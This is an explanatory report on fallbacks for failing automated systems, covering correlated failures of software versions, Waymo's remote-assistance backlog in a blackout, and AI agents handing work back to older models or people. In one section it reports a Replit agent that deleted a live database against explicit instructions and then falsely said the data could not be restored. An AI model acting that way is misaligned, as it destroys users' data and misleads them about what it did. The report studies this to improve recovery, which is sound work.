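An obvious remedy is to have separate teams write the main program and the backup. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities worked separately to write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and the researchers accepted it only after it passed 200 trial cases. They then ran every program on a million random cases.

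Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many cases as independent failures would have produced. In two of those cases, eight programs failed.

In the published counts, an average program failed on about 700 of the million cases, and two programs picked at random failed together on about 13. Multiplying the two failure rates, as if the programs failed independently, would have predicted fewer than one joint failure. A separately written backup would still have been very useful, because it would have been right in about 98% of the cases where the main program was wrong.

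Algirdas Avižienis, who pioneered the use of multiple program versions, and others objected that Knight and Leveson hadn't followed the strict development methods he and his colleagues recommended, and that professionals might have done better. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence and never claimed that multiple versions were useless. A majority vote among three of the programs would have failed about 19 times less often than a single one, by the same counts. Better methods might have removed some of the shared errors, but there is reason to doubt they would remove them all.

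Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had given that reason in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others, and programmers who never speak to each other can still stumble on the same ones. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and every program fails on 10% of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 1 input in a million. In fact both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or 1 in 10,000. In general, if θ is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input:

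chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard, so programs written by separate teams using similar methods will almost always fail together more often than if their failures were independent. Language models trained on similar data have much the same problem. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that when the two programs use different methods, the variance is replaced by the covariance between their patterns of difficulty. This covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the pair can then fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

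### What independence requires

Giving the fallback a different task usually helps more than having another team repeat the original one. A chemical plant's shutdown system checks one temperature and closes one valve without recalculating how much cooling is needed, so an error in the cooling calculation can't affect it. Ariane 5's backup would have survived the input that stopped the main unit if it had been a simpler system without the faulty calculation.

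The fallback also needs its own source of information. Two programs that read the same faulty sensor will agree and both be wrong. In the Cruise crash, the wheels provided evidence that didn't depend on the car's view of the pedestrian. A fault in anything else the two systems share, such as a power supply, data link, map or specification, can also affect both. The specification is easy to overlook, because separate teams can follow it faithfully and build the same mistake into both systems.

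Engineers can look for these shared dependencies by listing what could stop the main system and asking whether the fallback would still work in each case. They also need to ask what the fallback will do with the input that caused the failure. The British backup was working properly when it took over, but it failed because it started by processing the same flight plan again.

An independent fallback shares little with the main system, so it usually has less information about the situation. It has to act on crude signals, which may cause false alarms or arrive late. The Cruise car, for example, got the right signal from its wheels only four seconds after it had started to drag the pedestrian.

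## Remote operators and simultaneous requests for help

Robotaxi companies keep staff on duty, in offices that can be thousands of miles away, to advise cars that get stuck. Having each person help many cars saves money, and it works because cars usually need help at different times. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused Waymo's cars to send so many requests at once that the staff fell behind, and waiting cars blocked streets.

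### How remote assistance works

Remote assistance is advice that a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle without steering it. For example, a robotaxi might stop at a street that a delivery truck has half blocked and send a request for help, with views from its outside cameras and, in some designs, the path it plans to take. The person may answer a question, approve the plan or suggest another path. The car's software checks the response against its sensor data, then follows, delays or rejects it. The person returns to a pool of staff and helps the next car.

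Waymo's staff do not watch particular cars continuously, so when a request for help arrives, they have to understand a scene they haven't been following. A driver who looks up from a film has to do the same, but the staff usually face a narrower question.

Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff in February 2026. All seven said that the vehicle's software keeps control of the driving and would ignore dangerous advice. Tesla also lets its staff drive a car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. If nobody answers a request for help, the vehicle is supposed to handle the situation without them. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that one of Aurora's driverless trucks would then make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

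Markey's staff collected the companies' figures for transmission delay in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | not reported |
| Nuro | 200 ms | not reported |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to person, 80 ms back | not reported |
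| Zoox | not reported | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | not reported | not reported |

The report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but says that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. These delays probably matter much less for advice. A car at 30 mph travels about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds, and many cars asking for help are stationary. Waymo says the whole exchange, including the time a person takes to look and reply, lasts "a matter of seconds" on average. When all staff are busy, the wait can be far longer.

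Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Fewer may be available for a given request, because staff can handle only the types of request they are certified for, and the total includes a specialist team for collisions and other emergencies.

### The San Francisco blackout

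On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns to cross. But the cars sometimes sent a person a confirmation request first, a precaution from the company's early operations.

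This had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many requests came in at once that they created a backlog, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The company acknowledged that slow replies had added to congestion. Unlike the cars in Wuhan, which may have lost their link, at least some of these cars could still reach remote staff.

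Accounts differ on when the problems began. At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo product director said the cars performed well early on, but requests overloaded the system as the blackout continued into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reported. The head of the city's emergency department said problems with driverless cars started almost immediately.

Waymo's cars stopped for at least two minutes 1,593 times, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. But Waymo said in a filing to the state regulator that only 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Some cars must therefore have stopped more than once, so SFCTA's figure is a count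 of stops rather than vehicles.

People had to retrieve Waymo vehicles by hand at least 63 times, and the city's first responders moved at least two of them. Three vehicles directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed its response to these calls. This was another common-cause failure, because the same surge left cars stuck and delayed the city's calls for help with them.

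Waymo suspended the service that evening, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. It resumed service the next afternoon. Philip Koopman told Fortune that the company should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having problems. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't handle so many cars at once.

The order in which staff answer requests may also matter. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Advising a car at the back of a jam doesn't help until the car in front moves, so answering requests in the order they arrive can waste the staff's limited time. Smith also suggests that the cars might have rejected everything the staff could recommend. A car that is able to reject bad advice can stay stuck if it also rejects good advice.

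He also questions whether a car that pauses in a traffic lane to wait for advice belongs at Level 4, where the system is supposed to perform its own fallback. He argues that Level 3 may be the better label if the car waits where a human driver would not.

Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It has also given more training to the staff who answer its emergency line and introduced a system for ranking problems by urgency. At the hearing it declined to say how long its disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic, how many remote staff it had for each operating car, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

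### How a backlog forms

The size of a backlog depends on how often cars ask for help and how fast people can answer. Waymo has not published either figure, so the numbers in this example are illustrative.

If each request takes 30 seconds of a person's time, 70 people can answer 140 requests a minute. If 1,000 cars each ask for help after every five minutes of driving, they initially send 200 requests a minute, so the backlog grows by 60 a minute.

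The growth slows because a waiting car doesn't reach the next junction and ask again. It stops once the cars still driving send only as many requests as the staff can answer:

cars driving = answers per minute × minutes of driving between requests

That gives 140 × 5 = 700 cars driving and 300 stopped. The staff release 140 cars a minute, so each request keeps a car stopped for about 300/140 = 2.1 minutes.

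| Staff | Time per answer | Driving between requests | Cars stopped at any moment | Stop per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 300 | 2.1 minutes |
| 70 | 60 seconds | 5 minutes | 650 | 9.3 minutes |
| 20 | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 800 | 20 minutes |
| 70 | 30 seconds | 10 minutes | about 50 | 0.5 minutes |

Doubling the time per answer makes each stop more than four times as long. Answers could easily take twice as long in a real blackout, because the backlog would fill junctions with stopped cars, and operators would find a full junction harder to understand than an empty one.

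Average demand is a poor guide to how many staff such an event requires. Suppose that on an ordinary day each of the 1,000 cars asks for help once an hour, which makes about 17 requests a minute and keeps about eight people busy. If the requests are independent, all the members of a team of 20 would be busy at once less than 0.1% of the time, so a manager might reasonably regard a team of 70 as wasteful. In the blackout, 20 people would leave 800 cars stopped, and even 70 would not be enough.

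When cars request help independently, a larger fleet needs fewer spare staff per car, because random variation in requests grows only with the square root of the number of cars. A fleet 100 times larger has swings ten times larger. But a blackout affects every car in the area at once, so the surge in requests grows in proportion to the number of cars. Waymo plans to expand its fleet to 20,000, according to an October 2026 headline in Claims Journal. At its February ratio of staff to cars, it would need about 470 people on duty, and a shared event could still overwhelm them.

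The last row of the table supports Waymo's decision to reduce unnecessary confirmations. Halving the requests cuts the number of stopped cars from 300 to about 50 without extra staff. But this remedy works only for events the designers have prepared for, and the next surge may come from a flood or an earthquake. Suspending the service early depends less on foresight, provided the cars can park without asking for help.

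### A wrong answer in Austin

A remote operator's quick answer can also be wrong. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

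A Waymo sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the worker replied. Nobody was hurt.

Markey asks in his report whether the worker had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Half of Waymo's remote staff are in the Philippines and need only a local licence, but this worker was in Michigan and presumably had an American one. Delay is also an unlikely explanation. The typical delay from Waymo's US centres is 150 milliseconds, and four cars passed the bus after the Waymo stopped and before the worker replied. The connection may have been unusually slow that morning, but it seems more likely that the worker simply misread the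 scene.

The NTSB has not determined the cause, and its page still gave only preliminary findings in September 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

In this case, the AI system stopped correctly and its human fallback made the situation worse. Designers could make such errors less likely by requiring a second person to confirm when a worker says the signals are off, though this would give the staff more work. Wrongly saying the signals are on only makes the car wait a little longer, while wrongly saying they are off may lead it to drive past children crossing the road.

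Speed and accuracy may also conflict. Waymo assesses its remote staff on both correctness and handling time. During a surge, quicker answers would shorten the queue but leave staff less time to look at each scene. There is no evidence that haste caused the Austin error.

Software also caused errors around school buses. Waymo had recalled its software the month before because cars that had stopped for a bus sometimes set off again too early, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The software had wrongly classified the cars as being in the bus's way. Waymo finished installing a fix in November 2025, but most of the known violations happened after that. NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles a year later to find out why, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).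 The number of later cases that involved wrong advice is not public.

### How much the cars depend on advice

The companies argue that advice plays a small part in driving. Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of their requests before a person answers, and that requests per mile have fallen. All seven companies refused to say how often their cars send requests for help, so outsiders can't check these claims directly.

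Waymo's staffing figures support part of the claim. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Spread over 400,000 paid rides, that is less than two minutes per ride, even if nobody is ever idle, so people clearly aren't doing most of the driving.

But cars that use little remote help on average can still depend on it heavily in particular situations. Slow answers added to the congestion during the blackout, so many cars evidently did not resolve their questions in time. The remaining requests may also become less familiar as the software improves. Motional says that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now, because its cars have become better at getting around them.

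The companies also argue that a car can reject bad advice. This protects well against some errors. Waymo's letter to Markey describes a car that delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path. The car could detect the cyclist with its own sensors.

The Austin car had requested help with something its software had not resolved, so it had much less basis for rejecting the answer. The ability to reject advice protects best against advice that contradicts what the car can already detect, so it protects least when the car most needs advice.

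Remote staff can still be useful after a crash. When a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, the car stopped in its lane. The child reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote worker in Novi called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The worker had time to act because the car did not have to move immediately, whereas the Cruise car had begun to pull over before its remote staff connected.

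### New rules for remote staff

California has passed laws on both response times and capacity. Under the first, passed in 2024, companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds since 1 July 2026. Had that rule applied during the December 2025 blackout, it would have helped the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold, but answering the phone doesn't guarantee that anyone can move the car.

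The state's new reporting rules may miss many of the stops in a similar failure. Companies must report a car that stops in a traffic lane if somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away. A car that waits ten minutes for advice and then drives off doesn't seem to meet that definition, so companies probably wouldn't have had to report most of the 1,593 long stops in San Francisco.

A law signed in September 2026 goes further, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026). From July 2028, companies must have enough staff to respond immediately to every request, and enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions they expect. Planning for simultaneous requests is the right approach, but each company works out that largest number for itself. If its analysis leaves out a citywide blackout, it could meet the communications requirement and still lack the capacity to handle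 one.

An earlier version of the bill required at least one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles. With all 3,000 of Waymo's vehicles on the road, that would have meant 1,000 people on duty instead of about 70. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* called the bill's mandates arbitrary. For the ratio, that criticism is partly justified, because the number of staff needed depends on how often cars ask for help and how long each answer takes. A simulated blackout test would measure both.

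Federal proposals focus more on where the staff work. The BUILD America 250 Act, a bill in Congress, would require remote assistants to be in the United States, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). Markey also plans a bill with standards for location, delay, qualifications and reporting. A location rule would not have prevented the error in Austin, and moving the same number of staff to another country would not shorten a queue.

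Koopman wants regulators to demand proof that a company can handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). California law exempts companies from its immediate-response requirement when a wider telecommunications failure cuts off the cars. This is reasonable because no number of staff can advise a car they can't reach. The cars would then have to get out of traffic by themselves, and the law requires companies to send technicians, where appropriate, to any car that staff can't recover remotely. After an earthquake, the technicians might have to reach hundreds of cars on damaged or blocked roads.

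## Older models and people taking over from software agents

Software agents are AI systems that use tools to work through a task, for example by editing files, querying databases and sending messages. When an agent stops halfway, a company can switch to an older model or give the job to an engineer. Half-finished code can usually wait, so time is less of a problem than for drivers and pilots. The harder problems are finding a replacement with enough skill, working out what the agent was doing, and reversing what it has already done.

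### How far behind an older model is

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their ability by the length of the tasks they can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Researchers estimate how long skilled people take to complete each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and then fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

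*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon of the leading models, meaning the length of the tasks they can manage, now doubles about every 3.6 months. It therefore grows about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6)). The best public models reach up to 27 hours. At this rate, a fallback six months older would have a horizon of about 8.5 hours, and one a year older about 2.7 hours.

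An older model should therefore cope with short jobs but not with many of the long ones, which are presumably why the company adopted the newer agent. Success half the time is also a low standard for a fallback. In METR's example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Running a fallback again would not help with tasks it fails every time.

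Time-horizon measurements use whole tasks, which the model starts from scratch with clear instructions. A fallback takes over a task that another model has partly done. This could be easier, because some of the work is finished, or harder, because some of it is wrong.

### Continuing another model's work

In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) tested whether 15 open-weight models could recover from misleading reasoning and build on good reasoning.

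One test of whether 15 models could recover from misleading reasoning used problems they could already solve. Each model's reasoning was stopped partway, and a passage of its reasoning about a different problem was inserted. On average, the models still solved 74.9% of the maths problems and 59.1% of the coding problems. Being good at maths did not ensure recovery. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest maths score of the 15 but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while the much smaller and weaker Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time. An irrelevant passage is fairly easy to spot, so a plausible mistake about the right problem might be harder to recover from.

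Li and Goyal tested guidance by giving weaker models the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning on problems they solved at most once in eight attempts. On the maths problems that were hard for all of the weaker models, none got more than 9.2% right. Coding scores reached 47.3%, but most of the stronger model's passages already contained the answer.

Results are more encouraging for agents that work on real code. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 500 issues from public software projects, where an agent has to change the code so that it passes the project's tests. They replaced a strong model with a weaker one, or the reverse, at seven points between the start and the middle of a typical run.

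| Issues resolved | Claude: Opus 4.7, then Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6: Sol, then Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 54.6% | 63.6% |
| Weaker model takes over the files only | 60.9% | 75.4% |
| Weaker model takes over the files and the full record | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| Stronger model alone | 75.8% | 85.8% |

The weaker model did better when it inherited the stronger one's work than when it started from scratch. With the full record, it kept half of the stronger model's advantage in the Claude pair and almost four-fifths in the GPT pair. This is consistent with the maths result, because Li and Goyal chose problems that the weaker model could hardly ever solve, whereas Haiku and Luna could resolve more than half of these issues by themselves. The stronger agent may also have already found the faulty file or tried a test, which would help any successor.

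Haiku 4.5 is an older release than Opus 4.7, so the Claude pair resembles a switch to an older model. The two GPT models are from the same generation. In both pairs, though, the strong model stopped because the researchers interrupted it, much as an outage would. A model that stops because it is stuck leaves less good work behind.

In the opposite switch, a stronger model took over from a weaker one and resolved fewer issues than when it started from scratch. With the full record, Opus resolved 69.2% of the issues that Haiku had begun, compared with 79.2% when it started fresh. Sol resolved 67.5% after Luna, compared with 83.7%. Hiding the weaker model's record but keeping its edits raised the rates after a switch to 72.4% for Opus and 79.7% for Sol. For Opus and Haiku, starting again was also cheaper, at $0.90 per issue instead of $1.61, even counting the discarded work. So a capable fallback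 may do best by discarding what it inherits, as long as the agent has changed nothing outside the code.

*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) tested which records help a model take over another agent's unfinished work. They interrupted an agent at 181 points across 75 coding tasks. Three successor models then continued from the files alone, or from the files plus a full log, a summary or a structured note. The note listed the changed files, the latest test results and what remained uncertain.

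At 110 of those points, the code still needed work. Successors completed 13.6% to 23.6% of these tasks when given only the files, and 23.6% to 28.2% when also given whichever record helped them most. Across all 181 points they succeeded 34% to 53% of the time, but this overstates how well they finish incomplete work, because at a third of the points the agent had already solved the task and the successor only had to avoid breaking it.

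Records had a clearer effect on effort, cutting the median number of steps by 20% to 59%. They were especially useful when the first agent had seen a test fail and begun to respond, because the files alone don't show which test failed or why the agent changed a line. One interpretation that fits both studies is that successors save work when they read a capable agent's record but are misled by a confused agent's.

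One model can also take over a conversation from another. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, had one of nine models handle the early turns and another give the final reply. On a test of following accumulated instructions, the switch changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points, compared with letting the final model handle the whole conversation. Of the 72 possible switches, 18 had a statistically significant effect, while chance alone would produce about four. The largest gain came when GPT-5-nano took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the largest loss came when Claude Haiku 4.5 took over from GPT-5-nano. A company can't predict the effect of a switch from each model's own score, so it has to test the pair it plans to use.

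### When both models make the same mistake

An older model helps only if it can get right what the newer one got wrong. Language models share many of their mistakes, so whatever made the newer model fail is likely to make the older one fail too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. If each question had three wrong options, models choosing among them at random would agree about a third of the time.

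A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so for about 83% of the questions the best model got wrong (7.9 of 9.5 percentage points), at least one other model was right. But a company has to choose its fallback before it knows which questions its main model will get wrong.

Models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that the errors of each pair had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82. Some correlation is unavoidable because all forecasters tend to miss unlikely events, but the paper puts the usual figure for human forecasters at only 0.1 to 0.3.

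An older model from the same company is probably a worse fallback than a rival's model in one respect, which is that it is more likely to share the original model's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike when two models had the same developer or architecture, and also when the models were accurate. An older model's lower accuracy might therefore make its errors a little more independent, but it would also make more of them.

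How well an older model works as a fallback depends on why the newer model stopped. After an outage, the older model makes roughly its usual number of mistakes. But if the newer model misread an ambiguous contract, the older one may well misread it in the same way. Staff could then take the matching answers as confirmation that the reading is correct.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic abruptly disabled both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its other models remained available. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reported the models' return on 1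 July.

The shutdown handed work back to users of the two models without warning, but older models were ready to take over. Switching was probably easy because the models had launched only three days earlier, as Stan (2026) notes in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, so most customers could presumably return to whatever they had been using that week. It might be harder six months after a launch, when a company might have given its agents much longer tasks, rewritten its instructions to suit the new model and stopped checking that the old one still worked.

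The fallback also remained available because the order covered only two models. An order against the whole company, or an outage of its servers, would have made the older models unavailable too. A model from another supplier, or an open-weight model that the customer runs on its own computers, avoids this shared dependency. Either is useful only if the customer has already connected it to the same files and tools.

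### Undoing what an agent has done

A fallback can take over unfinished work more easily if it can first restore a good state. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the state at some moment, and a rollback restores it. A compensating action is a new action that offsets an old one, as a refund offsets a payment.

Suppose an agent at an online shop confuses two customers with the same name. It changes the wrong customer's order to express delivery, charges her card $40 and emails her a confirmation containing the other customer's address. An employee who takes over might go through these steps:

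1. Stop the agent, so that it doesn't act again during the repair.
2. Read the log of its actions. Without one, the employee might never learn about the email.
3. Deal with the actions in reverse order, because later ones can depend on earlier ones. The refund, for example, may need a payment reference stored with the order.
4. Check the result with the card company and the database, since a refund can fail too.

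| What the agent did | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the email | A correction and an apology | The customer has seen a stranger's address |
| Charged the card | A refund | A few days without the money, and perhaps an overdraft fee |
| Changed the order | Restore the saved value | Nothing, if nobody has acted on the change |

Database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described this approach in 1987 and called it a saga. *POLAR* (2026) summarises two recent versions for AI agents. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions while it plans a job, then runs them in reverse order if the job fails. STRATUS keeps a stack of the actions it has taken, and a separate undo agent reverses them. A language model writes SagaLLM's compensating actions, so they can contain mistakes too.

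*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly: a complete record of that state, the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has seen, received or acted on the change. The email fails the last requirement, and deleting the shop's copy would not change that.

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can call. They judged that 333 leave nothing to undo, mostly because they only read data. Of the other 203, they put 31 in the class that allows exact restoration and 115 in the hardest class to reverse. These are draft ratings from a small company. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance. Only 75 stayed the same, and 67 of the 73 that changed became stricter, so the draft may be too optimistic.

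A rollback can also cause damage. In experiments with text files, restoring a saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased a colleague's later work. A program that merged the versions kept both edits when they were in separate paragraphs and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. Similarly, in a database, deleting a table that the agent had created made the database look as it had before but destroyed a row that someone had since added.

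Designers can avoid much of this by delaying the steps that are hardest to reverse. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats a task as a unit that takes effect only if it meets its conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls it back or compensates for it. In the shop, the agent could change a copy of the order, reserve the $40 on the card without collecting it, and leave the email as a draft. If it failed at that point, the employee could cancel everything. But the method depends on the final check, and a check on the amount would have passed because the mistake was in the customer's identity.

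Few agent systems have functions for undoing changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory over time, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback. That count includes systems that can only correct their own stored memory. According to the survey, even fewer can undo effects such as payments.

### Testing an undo function

In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an undo function for coding agents and measured how much it helped. The program saves the agent's files and conversation each time the model makes a decision. An agent that is not making progress can choose an earlier checkpoint and write a short note about what it has learned. The program then restores the files and conversation saved there and adds the note.

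Giving the agent an undo function raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8% on 82 long engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of requirements. In one task, the agent had to repair a library for astronomy images while leaving six deliberately damaged test files alone. Using GPT-5.4 mini, the agent without the undo function repaired the library, then ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote the six files. It tried to recreate them but couldn't reproduce their contents. Starting from scratch restored the files but lost the repairs. The agent with the undo function made the same mistake, returned to the moment just before it and completed the task.

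Another of their tests comes closer to a handback. The researchers collected 50 runs in which the agent had failed the same requirement five times in a row, and made two copies of each. Agents that just continued completed 8% of them, while those that could use an undo function completed 30%, so most of the stuck runs failed even with undo. The same model made both attempts, so the test doesn't show how an older model or a person would do.

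Restoring both the files and the conversation mattered. Restoring only the conversation cut success on the full set of tasks to 43.9%, well below the rate with no undo function, presumably because the agent's memory no longer matched its files. Restoring only the files gave 65.9%, which fits Ganz and colleagues' finding that a record full of mistakes can hurt even a strong model's performance.

These tasks gave the undo function an advantage because an automatic checker showed the agent which requirement it had failed after each attempt. In ordinary work, a fault may go unnoticed for weeks, by which time other people have built on it. The function restores only files in the agent's working folder. It can't reverse a network request, so it would not have helped the shop's customer.

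### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, which also hosts its customers' apps. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it then deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies.

According to Lemkin's posts at the time, the agent reported that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it restored the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company was starting to separate customers' development databases from their live ones.

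The platform had kept its saved copies where the agent's command could not reach them, so the state could be recovered. The agent's diagnosis was wrong, and a less stubborn user might have accepted it and started retyping the records. Whoever takes over should check an agent's account of the damage against the system itself. In their experiment, KC and Budathoki told successors to treat the earlier agent's notes as evidence and to verify the code before relying on the notes.

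### Repairing code that an AI wrote

If no model is available, engineers have to maintain the code themselves. *Echoes of AI*, a 2025 experiment by Markus Borg and colleagues, suggests that AI-assisted code is not unusually hard to work with. It involved 151 people, nearly all professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant. Others then extended that code without AI. There was no significant difference between the AI-assisted code and the rest in how long this took or in the quality of the result.

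This is good evidence about the code itself, because the second group was randomly assigned its starting code. It is weaker evidence about handbacks from an autonomous agent. The first group directed the assistant and could reject what it wrote, and the second group extended a working program. An engineer who takes over from an agent may face a failing program that no one has read.

Lack of familiarity may be a bigger problem than the quality of the code. In the March 2025 paper that introduced METR's time horizons, outside contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as a codebase's regular maintainers on a handful of real issues. The contractors were skilled programmers, but they didn't know the code. If an agent writes most of a program and the staff approve its changes without studying them, the staff may end up closer to the contractors than to the maintainers. The finding described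 earlier, that programmers learned less when an AI wrote their code, is another reason to expect this.

Reading all of the agents' code in advance is rarely practical. If agents produce 20,000 lines a week and an engineer can review 400 lines an hour, a full review takes 50 hours, which is longer than one engineer's working week. A company could have an engineer focus on reviewing the code whose failure would do the most harm, such as payments and access rights, and make some of the changes there by hand.

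Engineers can also restore the last working version without first understanding the fault. Software teams routinely keep every earlier version of their code, which gives them a better fallback than most professions have. Restoring an old version works best soon after a bad change. If the new version has converted the customer database to a different format, the old version may not be able to read it. The old version may also contain a fault of its own, as Knight Capital's did.

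## Testing how many handed-back situations a fallback can recover

Fallback coverage is the probability that a fallback recovers from a state drawn at random from those the AI system hands back in service. For a fixed rule, this is the share of those states in the rule's recoverable set. People vary, so their coverage is an average over both the states and the staff who might be on duty.

Engineers more often test a fallback on a list of scenarios they wrote themselves. Passing nine out of ten scenarios doesn't show that the fallback can recover 90% of real handbacks, because the mix of real situations may be very different. The list also leaves out anything its writers didn't imagine, such as a pedestrian lying in front of a robotaxi.

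### Robots that take over from each other

The closest thing to a direct measurement of coverage comes from simulated robots. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, trained 160 AI controllers to keep four kinds of robot moving without falling over. They let one controller run a robot, saved states from the middle of its best runs, and started a different controller from each of those states. The table shows results for two of the four training methods, PPO and SAC, where both controllers were trained the same way.

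| Robot | PPO: fails from its own states | PPO: fails after taking over | SAC: fails from its own states | SAC: fails after taking over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.9% | 81.6% | 0.9% | 38.0% |
| Two-legged walker | 0.0% | 70.1% | 0.8% | 26.9% |
| One-legged hopper | 0.9% | 56.5% | 0.4% | 32.6% |
| Four-legged "ant" | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% |

The first controller could carry on from almost every starting state, so those states were recoverable and the failures came from the second controller's limits. The researchers observed that each humanoid controller balanced by holding the upper body in its own fixed posture. A controller that took over had to change the posture without losing balance, which it had never needed to do before. The four-legged robot tolerated these handovers much better because it is hard to tip over.

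Controllers trained to withstand disturbed sensor readings still failed on 75% to 89% of the walker states handed to them. Starting some training runs from states the controller had reached earlier in its own training cut the failure rate of SAC controllers by more than a factor of three in most settings.

A controller may also be able to predict when it will fail. SAC controllers estimate how much reward they will earn from a given state. When these controllers took over humanoids from other SAC controllers, the estimate averaged 103 in states where the new controller went on to fail and 305 where it succeeded. But it averaged 590 in states the controllers had reached themselves, so an alarm threshold based on those states would reject many others from which they could recover.

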